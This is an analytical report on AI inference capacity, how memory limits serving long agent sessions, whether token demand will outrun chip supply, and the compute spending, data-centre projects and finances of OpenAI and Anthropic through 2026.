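Operators make much better use of the hardware by serving many users at once. In each step, the cabinet reads the weights and produces one token for every user. Different users' tokens need different parts of the model, so with a hundred or more users it has to read nearly all 500 gigabytes of weights, but everyone shares that one reading. For B users the limit becomes:

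tokens per second ≤ B × memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of weights + B × bytes of stored context per user)

| Users at once | Data read per token produced | Upper limit, all users | Upper limit, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 GB | 35,000 tokens/s | 35,000 tokens/s |
| 100 | 5.3 GB | 109,000 tokens/s | 1,090 tokens/s |
| 500 | 1.3 GB | 450,000 tokens/s | 900 tokens/s |
| 870 | 0.9 GB | 674,000 tokens/s | 775 tokens/s |

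Going from 100 users to 870 raises total output sixfold, while the maximum speed for each user falls by less than a third. Beyond about 870 users, the chips take longer to do the arithmetic than to read from memory, so adding users slows everyone down without raising total output. The arithmetic includes processing new prompts, which operators fit into the time when the chips would otherwise be waiting for memory.

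Speculative decoding further reduces how often the main model's weights must be read. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, so each correct prediction avoids a full read. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly triples decoding speed for a given number of users. Speculative decoding doesn't speed up prefill, so total output rises only 1.6- to 2-fold.

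### Why agents need so much memory

Sharing the weights helps less when conversations are long, because each user still needs a separate stored context. A coding agent can easily build up 128,000 tokens of instructions, program code and earlier output. Storing this context for Kimi K2.6 takes about 4.5 gigabytes, 16 times as much as an 8,000-token context. Without speculative decoding, a GB200 cabinet can produce at most about 130,000 tokens a second for such agents, however many it serves, because it must read 4.5 gigabytes for each token.

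The contexts also take up memory, and once the weights are loaded, the cabinet has room for roughly 2,900 contexts of that length. According to SemiAnalysis, long conversations use so much high-bandwidth memory that operators have to move some of the stored context to ordinary server memory or solid-state drives and retrieve it efficiently when the model needs it.

Agents already account for most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reported 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for people. The chief executive of the research firm Futurum expects the ratio to reach ten to one. The difference in computing work is smaller than the difference in tokens, because agents mostly reread text they have already processed. If that text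 is still in the cache, the chips don't have to repeat the prefill, the initial processing of the input, but they still have to keep the cached data in memory and read it again.

### How fast capacity for agents is growing

A rack of Nvidia's GB300s has the same H100-equivalent (H100e) rating as a rack of GB200s, but it holds 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory instead of 13.4 and is 50 per cent faster at 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI created its Inference Performance Index because of mismatches like this, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index.

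In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li combined the index with chip sales to calculate that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. Capacity for agents per H100e therefore rose by about 77 per cent (4.6 ÷ 2.6 = 1.77). Because the calculation uses sales, it includes chips that were not yet in service.

Memory bandwidth has also grown faster than compute. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips shipped so far have a combined bandwidth of 68 million to 75 million terabytes a second, and that this total has been growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. The range covers uncertainty about which versions of each chip customers bought, but not the larger uncertainty about how many chips the designers sold.

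### Supply of tokens and demand for them

In its May 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. It counted only the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of the world's compute. It also required that each user receive at least 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed that people find acceptable.

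Epoch AI then adjusted its formulas to fit 111 test runs published by SemiAnalysis. The best fit had the chips reaching 65 per cent of their rated speed in arithmetic but only 30 per cent of their rated memory bandwidth. This lowered the estimated output of a GB200 cabinet from 640,000 tokens a second, with speculative decoding, to 400,000. For all the chips together, the estimates were:

| Prompt length, with an answer of 1,000 tokens | Output tokens per second |
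|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens (an average request from a coding agent) | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens (a long agent session) | 500 million |

The last figure is probably much too low for real agents. Epoch AI assumes every request is new, so the chips have to process all 128,000 tokens of the prompt before producing any output. The computation this requires grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. An agent that continues an earlier session can reuse most of its stored context, which removes much of that computation and leaves memory as the main limit.

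Estimates of demand are rougher. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products. Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimated that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both figures had been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI expected the supply of tokens to grow only 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, in line with the growth in compute.

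These totals probably include prompts as well as answers. If there were eight prompt tokens for every output token, 5 billion tokens a second would include only about 560 million output tokens, less than 3 per cent of the 20 billion that the Blackwell chips could have produced. If demand grew tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand would take more than three years to catch up.

Epoch AI's warning that a "compute crunch" was near depends on a higher estimate of demand, based on how heavily staff at some companies use AI. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which included about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers were reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has around 30 million software engineers, and 47 per cent of developers in a 2025 survey said they used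 AI daily. If all these daily users matched Meta's average or Apple's limit, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Starting from 4 billion tokens a second, demand would overtake the 6 billion available for average coding requests in less than five months.

That upper figure is generous, since it treats a spending limit at one rich company as the normal use of 14 million engineers. But the comparison overstates the supply available to customers in some ways. Developers reserve much of their compute for R&D, and demand for tokens varies by hour. The best models are probably also larger than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token, and Epoch AI thinks profit explains only part of that difference. But the estimate also understates supply, because it left out chips that held about 60 per cent of the world's compute.

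Both growth rates are approximate. Providers cut their prices while token use was growing tenfold, and many of the added tokens may have come from small, cheap models, so demand for a large model at a fixed price probably grew more slowly. Supply growth depends on the task. Epoch AI assumed in May that supply was growing 3.4-fold a year, but it has since grown 2.6-fold a year measured by 8-bit compute and 4.6-fold measured by capacity for agents. At any of these rates, demand would still be growing faster than supply even if it were growing only fivefold.

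### Signs of a shortage in 2026

The clearest evidence of a shortage came from Anthropic, which reduced how much customers could use its models at peak hours and offered incentives to use them at other times. These measures suggest that capacity was short at the busiest times rather than all day.

One developer can run short of chips while the world as a whole has spare ones. Anthropic can serve its customers only with the chips it rents, and owners such as Google and Meta may not want to rent out the chips that run their own products.

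Epoch AI expected a general shortage of compute to raise the price of tokens from the largest models. Companies would keep paying for valuable work such as programming, while everyday users would move to smaller models. Those users might not notice a loss of quality, because small models have quickly come to match the previous best models.

In October 2026, Downing reported that memory shortages were getting worse and that agents' stored contexts could add to them. Makers of AI chips need the same memory, so a shortage limits both how many chips they can build and how many agents each chip can serve.

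### How many agents the chips of 2025 to 2027 could run

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used that limit to estimate future capacity. They calculated how many GB300-class chips could be supplied by projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip could run at once. An agent here means one continuous model session.

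With today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 employees working 40 hours each, so this corresponds to about 33 million to 170 million agents running at once. The comparison covers only hours, and an agent may work much faster than a person, with varying quality.

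The result depends heavily on the model. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient Chinese model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, at least 11 times as many. Developers of the leading closed models publish little about the models' design, so outsiders can't calculate precisely how many agents one chip can support.

Both figures assume that every chip runs agents all the time. If developers kept half the compute for R&D, as OpenAI did in 2025, the number of agents working for customers would fall by half. Some chips may also come into use later than planned because their data centres are not ready.

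Even so, the estimate suggests there could be a surplus. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20 per cent of this compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach an annualised rate of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Selling that 20 per cent by then would require demand to grow considerably faster than it has so far. Otherwise developers would have to cut prices, use more of the chips for research or leave some idle.

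## OpenAI: rented capacity and the Stargate campus in Abilene

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rents nearly all of its compute from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. It is the only leading developer to have published its total capacity over several years. That capacity was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave the figures in a blog post covered in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026).

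### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI converts these figures into H100-equivalents (H100e) using an assumed mix of Nvidia chips for each year. A simplified conversion uses only the overheads for Nvidia's GB200 systems, which bring facility power to 2.44 watts per watt a chip draws. An H100 draws 700 watts, so it requires about 1,710 watts of facility power. A Blackwell requires about 2,440 watts but counts as 2.5 H100e.

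| | Capacity added | Chip assumed | H100e added | Running total | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2023 | 0.2 GW | H100 | 117,000 | 117,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.4 GW | H100 | 234,000 | 351,000 | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.3 GW | Blackwell | 1,330,000 | 1,680,000 | 1,743,000 |

Power capacity grew about tenfold in two years and computing power about 17-fold, because Blackwells do more work per watt.

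The result depends on whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures refer to facility power or IT power, which OpenAI doesn't specify. If they refer to IT power, the factor of 1.4 for cooling and losses no longer applies and the total rises to about 2.4 million H100e, above the top of Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval, 2.19 million.

OpenAI's spending provides a separate check on the estimate of its compute. Media reports put its cloud bill for 2025 at $16 billion. If its compute grew at a steady rate from 386,000 to 1.743 million H100e, it averaged about 900,000 over the year. That is 7.9 billion H100e-hours over 8,760 hours, at about $2 per H100e-hour. Clouds rented out H100s for roughly $2 to $3 an hour in 2025, and large customers paid the least, so the reported spending is consistent with the compute estimate. The check is loose, because compute 30 per cent lower or higher than estimated would still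 imply a believable price of $2.90 or $1.55.

Epoch AI thinks that counting the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers might add about 25 per cent to the total, and at most 50 per cent.

### Capacity and spending in 2026

Testifying in May 2026 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing power that year (Reuters, *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*, 2026). It had spent about $30 million in 2017.

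In 2025 OpenAI paid $16 billion for an average of about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, or roughly $14 billion per gigawatt for a year's use. At that price, its $50 billion budget for 2026 would pay for an average of 3.5 gigawatts. If growth is steady, OpenAI would end the year with nearly 6 gigawatts, close to the outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI expected that growth to quadruple OpenAI's computing power again, to about 7 million H100e. The budget may buy less, because the hourly price of rented chips had risen about 30 per cent by May.

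OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (2026) reported a goal of 30 gigawatts by 2030. If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate from 1.9 to 30 gigawatts over five years, OpenAI would pay for about 51 gigawatt-years. At $14 billion per gigawatt-year, that would cost a little over $700 billion.

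OpenAI's own forecasts are in the same range, but they have risen since February 2026, when a source told Reuters that the target was roughly $600 billion through 2030. By September the forecast was about $750 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026). A July presentation to investors gave a still higher figure, $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The totals may differ partly because they include different things.

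### Who owns and pays for Abilene

OpenAI's largest cluster is in Abilene, a city in west Texas. Several companies stand between OpenAI and the ground its chips are on:

| Layer | Company | How it is paid |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Lancium, a developer of sites with large power connections | By the owners of the buildings |
| Buildings | Crusoe, which builds and runs them, with the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Rent from Oracle |
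| Chips | Oracle | Fees from OpenAI |
| Use | OpenAI | Revenue from customers and money from investors |

Crusoe and its partners had raised $15 billion for the project by May 2025. About two-thirds was debt arranged by JPMorgan, and the rest was equity. Oracle has a 15-year lease on the buildings, according to gentic.news' *Stargate Abilene*. OpenAI pays Oracle, Oracle pays rent to the buildings' owners, and the owners repay the loans, so OpenAI owes nothing directly to the lenders.

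The price OpenAI pays for Abilene is not public, but it can be roughly estimated from OpenAI's larger contract with Oracle, which covers other sites. Press reports put that contract at $300 billion for 4.5 gigawatts over about five years from 2027, or about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At that rate, Abilene would cost OpenAI about $11 billion a year if the 4.5 gigawatts are IT power and $16 billion if they are facility power. Oracle has leased the Abilene buildings for 15 years, about three times the length of OpenAI's larger contract.

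### How the campus was built

Crusoe began clearing land at Abilene in the middle of 2024, more than six months before OpenAI announced Stargate. The campus has eight buildings, each designed for about 50,000 Blackwell chips and 103 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the stages as follows:

| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power | H100e | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
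| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | $3.9 billion |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | $7.8 billion |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | $15.6 billion |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | $23.4 billion |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion |

The firmest figures are from 10 September 2026, when Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. He gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI inferred their dates from satellite images, in which Building 8 looked about as finished in March 2026 as Building 3 had in September 2025. Epoch AI believes Building 3 started operating about seven months after the September image, so it assumed Building 8 would take equally long.

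The figures in the cost column are estimates, not actual spending. Epoch AI calculated them using its standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Its estimate for Abilene includes about $10 billion for buildings, land and substations, but Crusoe and its partners raised $15 billion. On-site power generation may account for part of the difference. According to Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centres, the campus draws on the Texas grid and also has gas turbines with an initial capacity of 360 megawatts, which took 13 months to install.

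Construction ran some months late. In 2025 the plan was to complete the last six buildings by mid-2026, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Building permits put the completion of Buildings 3 and 4 in March 2026, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* found that they were not online in June. Epoch AI estimates that they came online on 23 May, which may be a few weeks early.

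At the end of 2025, the two working buildings at Abilene held about 15 per cent of OpenAI's compute. If OpenAI reaches 7 million H100e at the end of 2026, the whole campus will hold about the same share.

### Stargate since January 2025

At the White House in January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a planned joint venture that would invest $500 billion in American data centres, with 10 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2029. In September 2025 the partners named five more sites and promised over $400 billion of investment within three years, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025).

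In April 2026 OpenAI wrote, in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), that it had already passed its goal of "securing" 10 gigawatts. This meant signed contracts, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explained. By then the name no longer referred to a single venture, and OpenAI used it for all its data-centre plans. In the same month, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites and only one in operation:

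| Site | Planned facility power | Developer | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Crusoe | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Vantage | End of 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | STACK Infrastructure | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | SB Energy (SoftBank) | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Vantage | End of 2028 |
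| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Related Digital | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | SoftBank and Foxconn | Unknown |

The plans total a little over 9 gigawatts, about an eighth of it at Abilene. SoftBank is to own the chips in Milam County and Lordstown, and Oracle is to own those at the other sites. The next site, in Shackelford County, had nothing online in July 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 3.6 million H100e there at a cost of $53 billion. That is more than three times Abilene's computing power for 1.7 times its cost, because the site will get newer chips.

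Some of the announced plans have changed. In early 2026, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and said it would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over the neighbouring 900-megawatt project with Crusoe. The sites in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, have fallen behind schedule. *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more* described a plan to build 1.5 gigawatts across the two states within 18 months, by spring 2027. Epoch AI now expects Milam County to take until the end of 2028. In Lordstown it could see cleared land but no large data centre under construction, and the town has since banned future ones.

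OpenAI has also added two projects larger than any on the list. In August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). The campus is in Pike County, Ohio. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) put OpenAI's share at up to roughly 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, with the first 800 megawatts due by 2028. Both figures may describe the whole campus, with only the larger one including cooling.

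For the other new project, OpenAI is departing from its practice of renting finished capacity. It announced in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* that it would itself design and develop a data centre in Georgia. It is contracting with the local utility for 3.2 gigawatts of power, to be delivered in stages between 2028 and 2032.

### Contracts with cloud companies and chip makers

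OpenAI had signed computing contracts worth $730 billion by mid-November 2026, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). AIStockWire is a small newsletter, but its total matches the sum of OpenAI's announced deals:

| Supplier | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | Stargate contract of 2025 |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 |
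| Amazon | $138 billion | $38 billion in November 2025, $100 billion more in February 2026 |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | Three contracts in 2025 |
| Cerebras | $20 billion | Contracts of 2026 for its inference chips |

These are face values, including upper limits that OpenAI may never reach, and they cover different numbers of years. It is also unclear how firmly the agreements bind OpenAI, because the cancellation terms of most are not public.

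Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier until January 2025 and then kept a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025, in the same agreement that committed OpenAI to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

Chip makers have offered OpenAI money or shares as well as chips. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, with an instalment for each of 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems that OpenAI put into use. The companies never signed a final contract for that sum. Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round. In August it also agreed to back the first phase of the Pike County campus with up to $105 billion, Bloomberg reported. That support is for a construction project and doesn't give OpenAI cash for its other bills.

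In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. In return, OpenAI can acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. It receives the shares in stages as it deploys the chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported that OpenAI will get some of its AMD capacity through TensorWave, a cloud company, under a six-year contract for 457 megawatts.

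OpenAI is also developing its own chip, Jalapeño. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, published in August 2026, Friar announced the first measured results and argued that hardware designed for OpenAI's workloads would be faster and more efficient.

### Revenue by source

OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. Each year, that was about $10 billion per gigawatt of year-end capacity. Friar presented this as a policy of committing money to data centres in stages as demand grows. But renting a gigawatt cost about $14 billion a year in 2025, so revenue did not cover the cost of compute, even at the year-end rate.

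Growth has since been uneven. Quarterly revenue rose 18 per cent to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, then almost 50 per cent to $10 billion in the third. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, attributed the recovery to new models, steep price cuts and a push into agents. OpenAI put its annualised revenue at roughly $50 billion at the end of September. That was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

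Brockman said that business customers now bring in more than half of revenue and that sales to them doubled in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. If businesses brought in more than $5 billion, double the previous quarter's figure, they accounted for at least three-quarters of the $3.3 billion increase in quarterly revenue. The rest of the revenue, mostly from consumers' ChatGPT subscriptions, came to less than $5 billion and grew more slowly.

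OpenAI's revenue from Codex, its coding agent, is hard to separate from its other revenue because it sells Codex both within ChatGPT subscriptions and by the token. Codex had 1.6 million weekly users in February 2026, more than triple the number at the start of the year, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). You and Bye (2026) suggest in *An update on AI's most important number* that the industry's growth in 2026 may have come from coding agents passing a threshold of usefulness, and that it could slow once customers have adopted them.

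OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By August they were bringing in about $1 billion a year, only about 2 per cent of the company's revenue in September.

OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales made through partners, so customers spend more on its models than these figures show.

### How much of the bill revenue covers

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
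|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Implied costs | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Share of costs covered by revenue | 40% | 48% |

The adjusted loss excludes share-based pay, which cost another $2.6 billion in the third quarter. With that included, revenue covered about 43 per cent of costs. An operating loss also differs from the cash a company uses, because some costs are paid earlier or later than they appear in the accounts.

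OpenAI's revenue for 2026 will be about $35 billion if it stays at September's rate through the last quarter. That would pay for 70 per cent of the $50 billion compute budget, before salaries, marketing and other costs.

Revenue covered a larger share of costs in the third quarter than in the second, but two quarters are too few to establish a trend. Over a longer period, revenue and compute spending have grown at about the same rate. Third-quarter revenue was almost three times its level a year earlier, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. If both keep growing at that pace, revenue will cover about the same share of costs, but the shortfall in dollars will triple each year.

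Investors pay the difference. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, which valued the company at $730 billion before the investment. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each. All three also do business with OpenAI: Amazon supplies cloud computing, Nvidia supplies chips and SoftBank develops data centres. Part of their investment will therefore return to them as payment.

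The $110 billion that OpenAI raised in February would last about two and a half years at the third quarter's rate of loss. The July presentation that Stan described projected that the company would use up $278 billion in cash, about two and a half times that amount.

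## Anthropic: revenue from coding agents and the compute it buys

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, overtook OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter its revenue covered 97 per cent of its operating costs, while OpenAI's covered about 43 per cent, counting share-based pay. Anthropic's finances are also better documented, because it had to file its accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. The 2026 figures in those accounts are unaudited.

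### Revenue from 2025 to the third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled to around $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to You and Bye. The company put it at $47 billion in May, and press reports put it at $65 billion by the end of July.

The accounts show what Anthropic actually earned. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the exact figures from the amended filing of 2 November, which give most of this table:

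| Quarter | Revenue | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | – | – |
| Fourth, 2025 | about $2.0 billion | $0.6 billion | about 45% |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $2.7 billion | about 135% |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is approximate. It is the $4.5 billion the press reported for the whole year minus the $2.5 billion in the accounts for the first nine months.

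The share-trading firm Augment points out in *Anthropic's S-1* that companies define annualised revenue in different ways, but Anthropic's annualised figures match the revenue in its accounts well. Second-quarter revenue was $46 billion at a yearly rate, close to the $47 billion given in May. Third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at a yearly rate, slightly above the $65 billion reported for the end of July. If July brought in a twelfth of $65 billion, August and September averaged about 6 per cent more than July. Most of the quarter's growth would then have come before August, but a small error in the July figure would change that result.

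### Coding agents, business customers and subscriptions

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, of which $13.1 billion, or about 80 per cent, came from businesses that pay by use (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The other $3.2 billion came from subscriptions and any other sales.

Customers can use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through a subscription or pay for it by the token. Its annualised revenue was $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. The February figure was about 18 per cent of the company's total. Other companies also build coding tools on Claude and pay for the tokens they use. One of them, Cursor, was Anthropic's largest customer in 2025, according to *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*,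 from the newsletter Where's Your Ed At. Anthropic's revenue from coding is therefore higher than the Claude Code figure, but its full share of the company's revenue is not public.

The number of Anthropic customers spending more than $1 million a year rose from 500 in February 2026 to over 1,000 by early April, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. By the end of September, more than 1,900 had spent that much over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had spent over $10 million.

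Most of the growth seems to come from existing customers using more. Anthropic reported "net revenue retention" of about 900 per cent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. If that ratio applied to all of its revenue, those customers would account for about $12.4 billion of the $17.0 billion earned in the third quarter, and new customers for the remaining $4.6 billion or so.

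### The slowdown in the third quarter

Revenue growing at 144 per cent a quarter would increase 36-fold in a year, which no company of this size could sustain. At 47 per cent a quarter, it would still increase 4.6-fold. That is close to Anthropic's pace in late 2025, so the first half of 2026 looks like the exception.

Price cuts explain only a little of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52 per cent. A shortage of chips may also have held sales back, since Anthropic limited customers' use at peak hours during the year. OpenAI's growth sped up in the same quarter, so competition is another possible cause.

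In February 2026 Epoch AI observed that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed from 10× a year to 7× since July 2025, but growth sped up again shortly afterwards. Anthropic told investors in the filing that it expects growth to decline over time.

### Compute spending as a share of revenue

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its compute spending has grown about 4× a year, compared with 3× at OpenAI, according to You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Compute cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*), including $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

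| Period | Revenue | Compute | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | 151% |
| First quarter, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 71% |
| Second quarter, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter, 2026 | $17.0 billion | almost $10 billion | almost 59% |

The 2025 row relies on press reports, but separate evidence also suggests that compute cost more than Anthropic earned that year. Where's Your Ed At, citing sources who knew the bills, reported that Anthropic paid Amazon's cloud $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Anthropic's revenue over the same period was $2.5 billion.

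Compute spending then fell as a share of Anthropic's revenue, because revenue grew much faster than 4× a year. OpenAI has seen no such fall. In the third quarter Anthropic's compute bill grew by more than 70 per cent and its revenue by 47 per cent, so the share rose again.

The bill also gives a rough idea of how much capacity Anthropic now rents. OpenAI paid about $14 billion per gigawatt for a year's use in 2025, and at that price $40 billion a year would rent nearly 3 gigawatts. Rental prices have since risen by about 30 per cent, so the same sum would now rent a little over 2 gigawatts. The figure could be higher because much of Anthropic's capacity uses Google and Amazon chips, which may rent for less than Nvidia's.

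### Why an operating profit became a loss

Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's operating costs rose by $6.9 billion and its revenue by $5.4 billion, turning an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Compute accounted for a little over $4 billion of the extra cost. Another $2.0 billion was a charge for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity, though the charge used no cash in the quarter.

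About half of the compute bill, $5.0 billion, was for capacity rented at short notice. Anthropic wrote in the filing that this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If the short-term capacity had cost 11 per cent less, Anthropic would have broken even. But without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion even at the prices it paid.

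The company's adjusted margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charge, better reflects the effect of expensive compute. It fell from 19 per cent of revenue to 15 per cent. Adjusted profit still rose, from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, but it would have been about $700 million higher at the earlier margin.

### Why the net loss was $23.3 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was about 40 times its operating loss. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $100 that can be converted into shares initially worth $100, and the shares triple in value, the note is worth $300. The company records the extra $200 as a loss, although it has paid nothing.

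Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and the notes are now converting into non-voting shares. The rise in Anthropic's valuation increased both the value of the notes and the recorded loss. Conversion leaves other shareholders with a smaller part of the company, but it doesn't use cash that could buy compute.

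Anthropic's net loss over the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment on financing agreements, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The operating loss was $1.3 billion, and other charges made up the remaining $9 billion or so.

### How revenue pays for more compute

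What a customer pays goes first towards the chips that answer the request. The rest helps pay for research and for everything else the company does. In the first half of 2026 the money went roughly as follows:

| | Amount | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $1.00 |
| Serving customers | $2.4 billion | $0.15 |
| Other compute, probably mostly research | $6.5 billion | $0.40 |
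| Staff, sales and all other costs | $8.0 billion | $0.49 |
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion | $0.04 |

The cost of serving customers comes from Kahn's article, which also puts the computing and infrastructure costs of research at $9.7 billion. That exceeds Anthropic's total compute bill for the period, so it probably includes researchers' pay.

A year earlier, serving customers cost about 88 cents of each dollar of revenue. Revenue has since grown 14-fold and the cost of serving customers 2.4-fold, so customers now pay for most of the research that investors used to fund.

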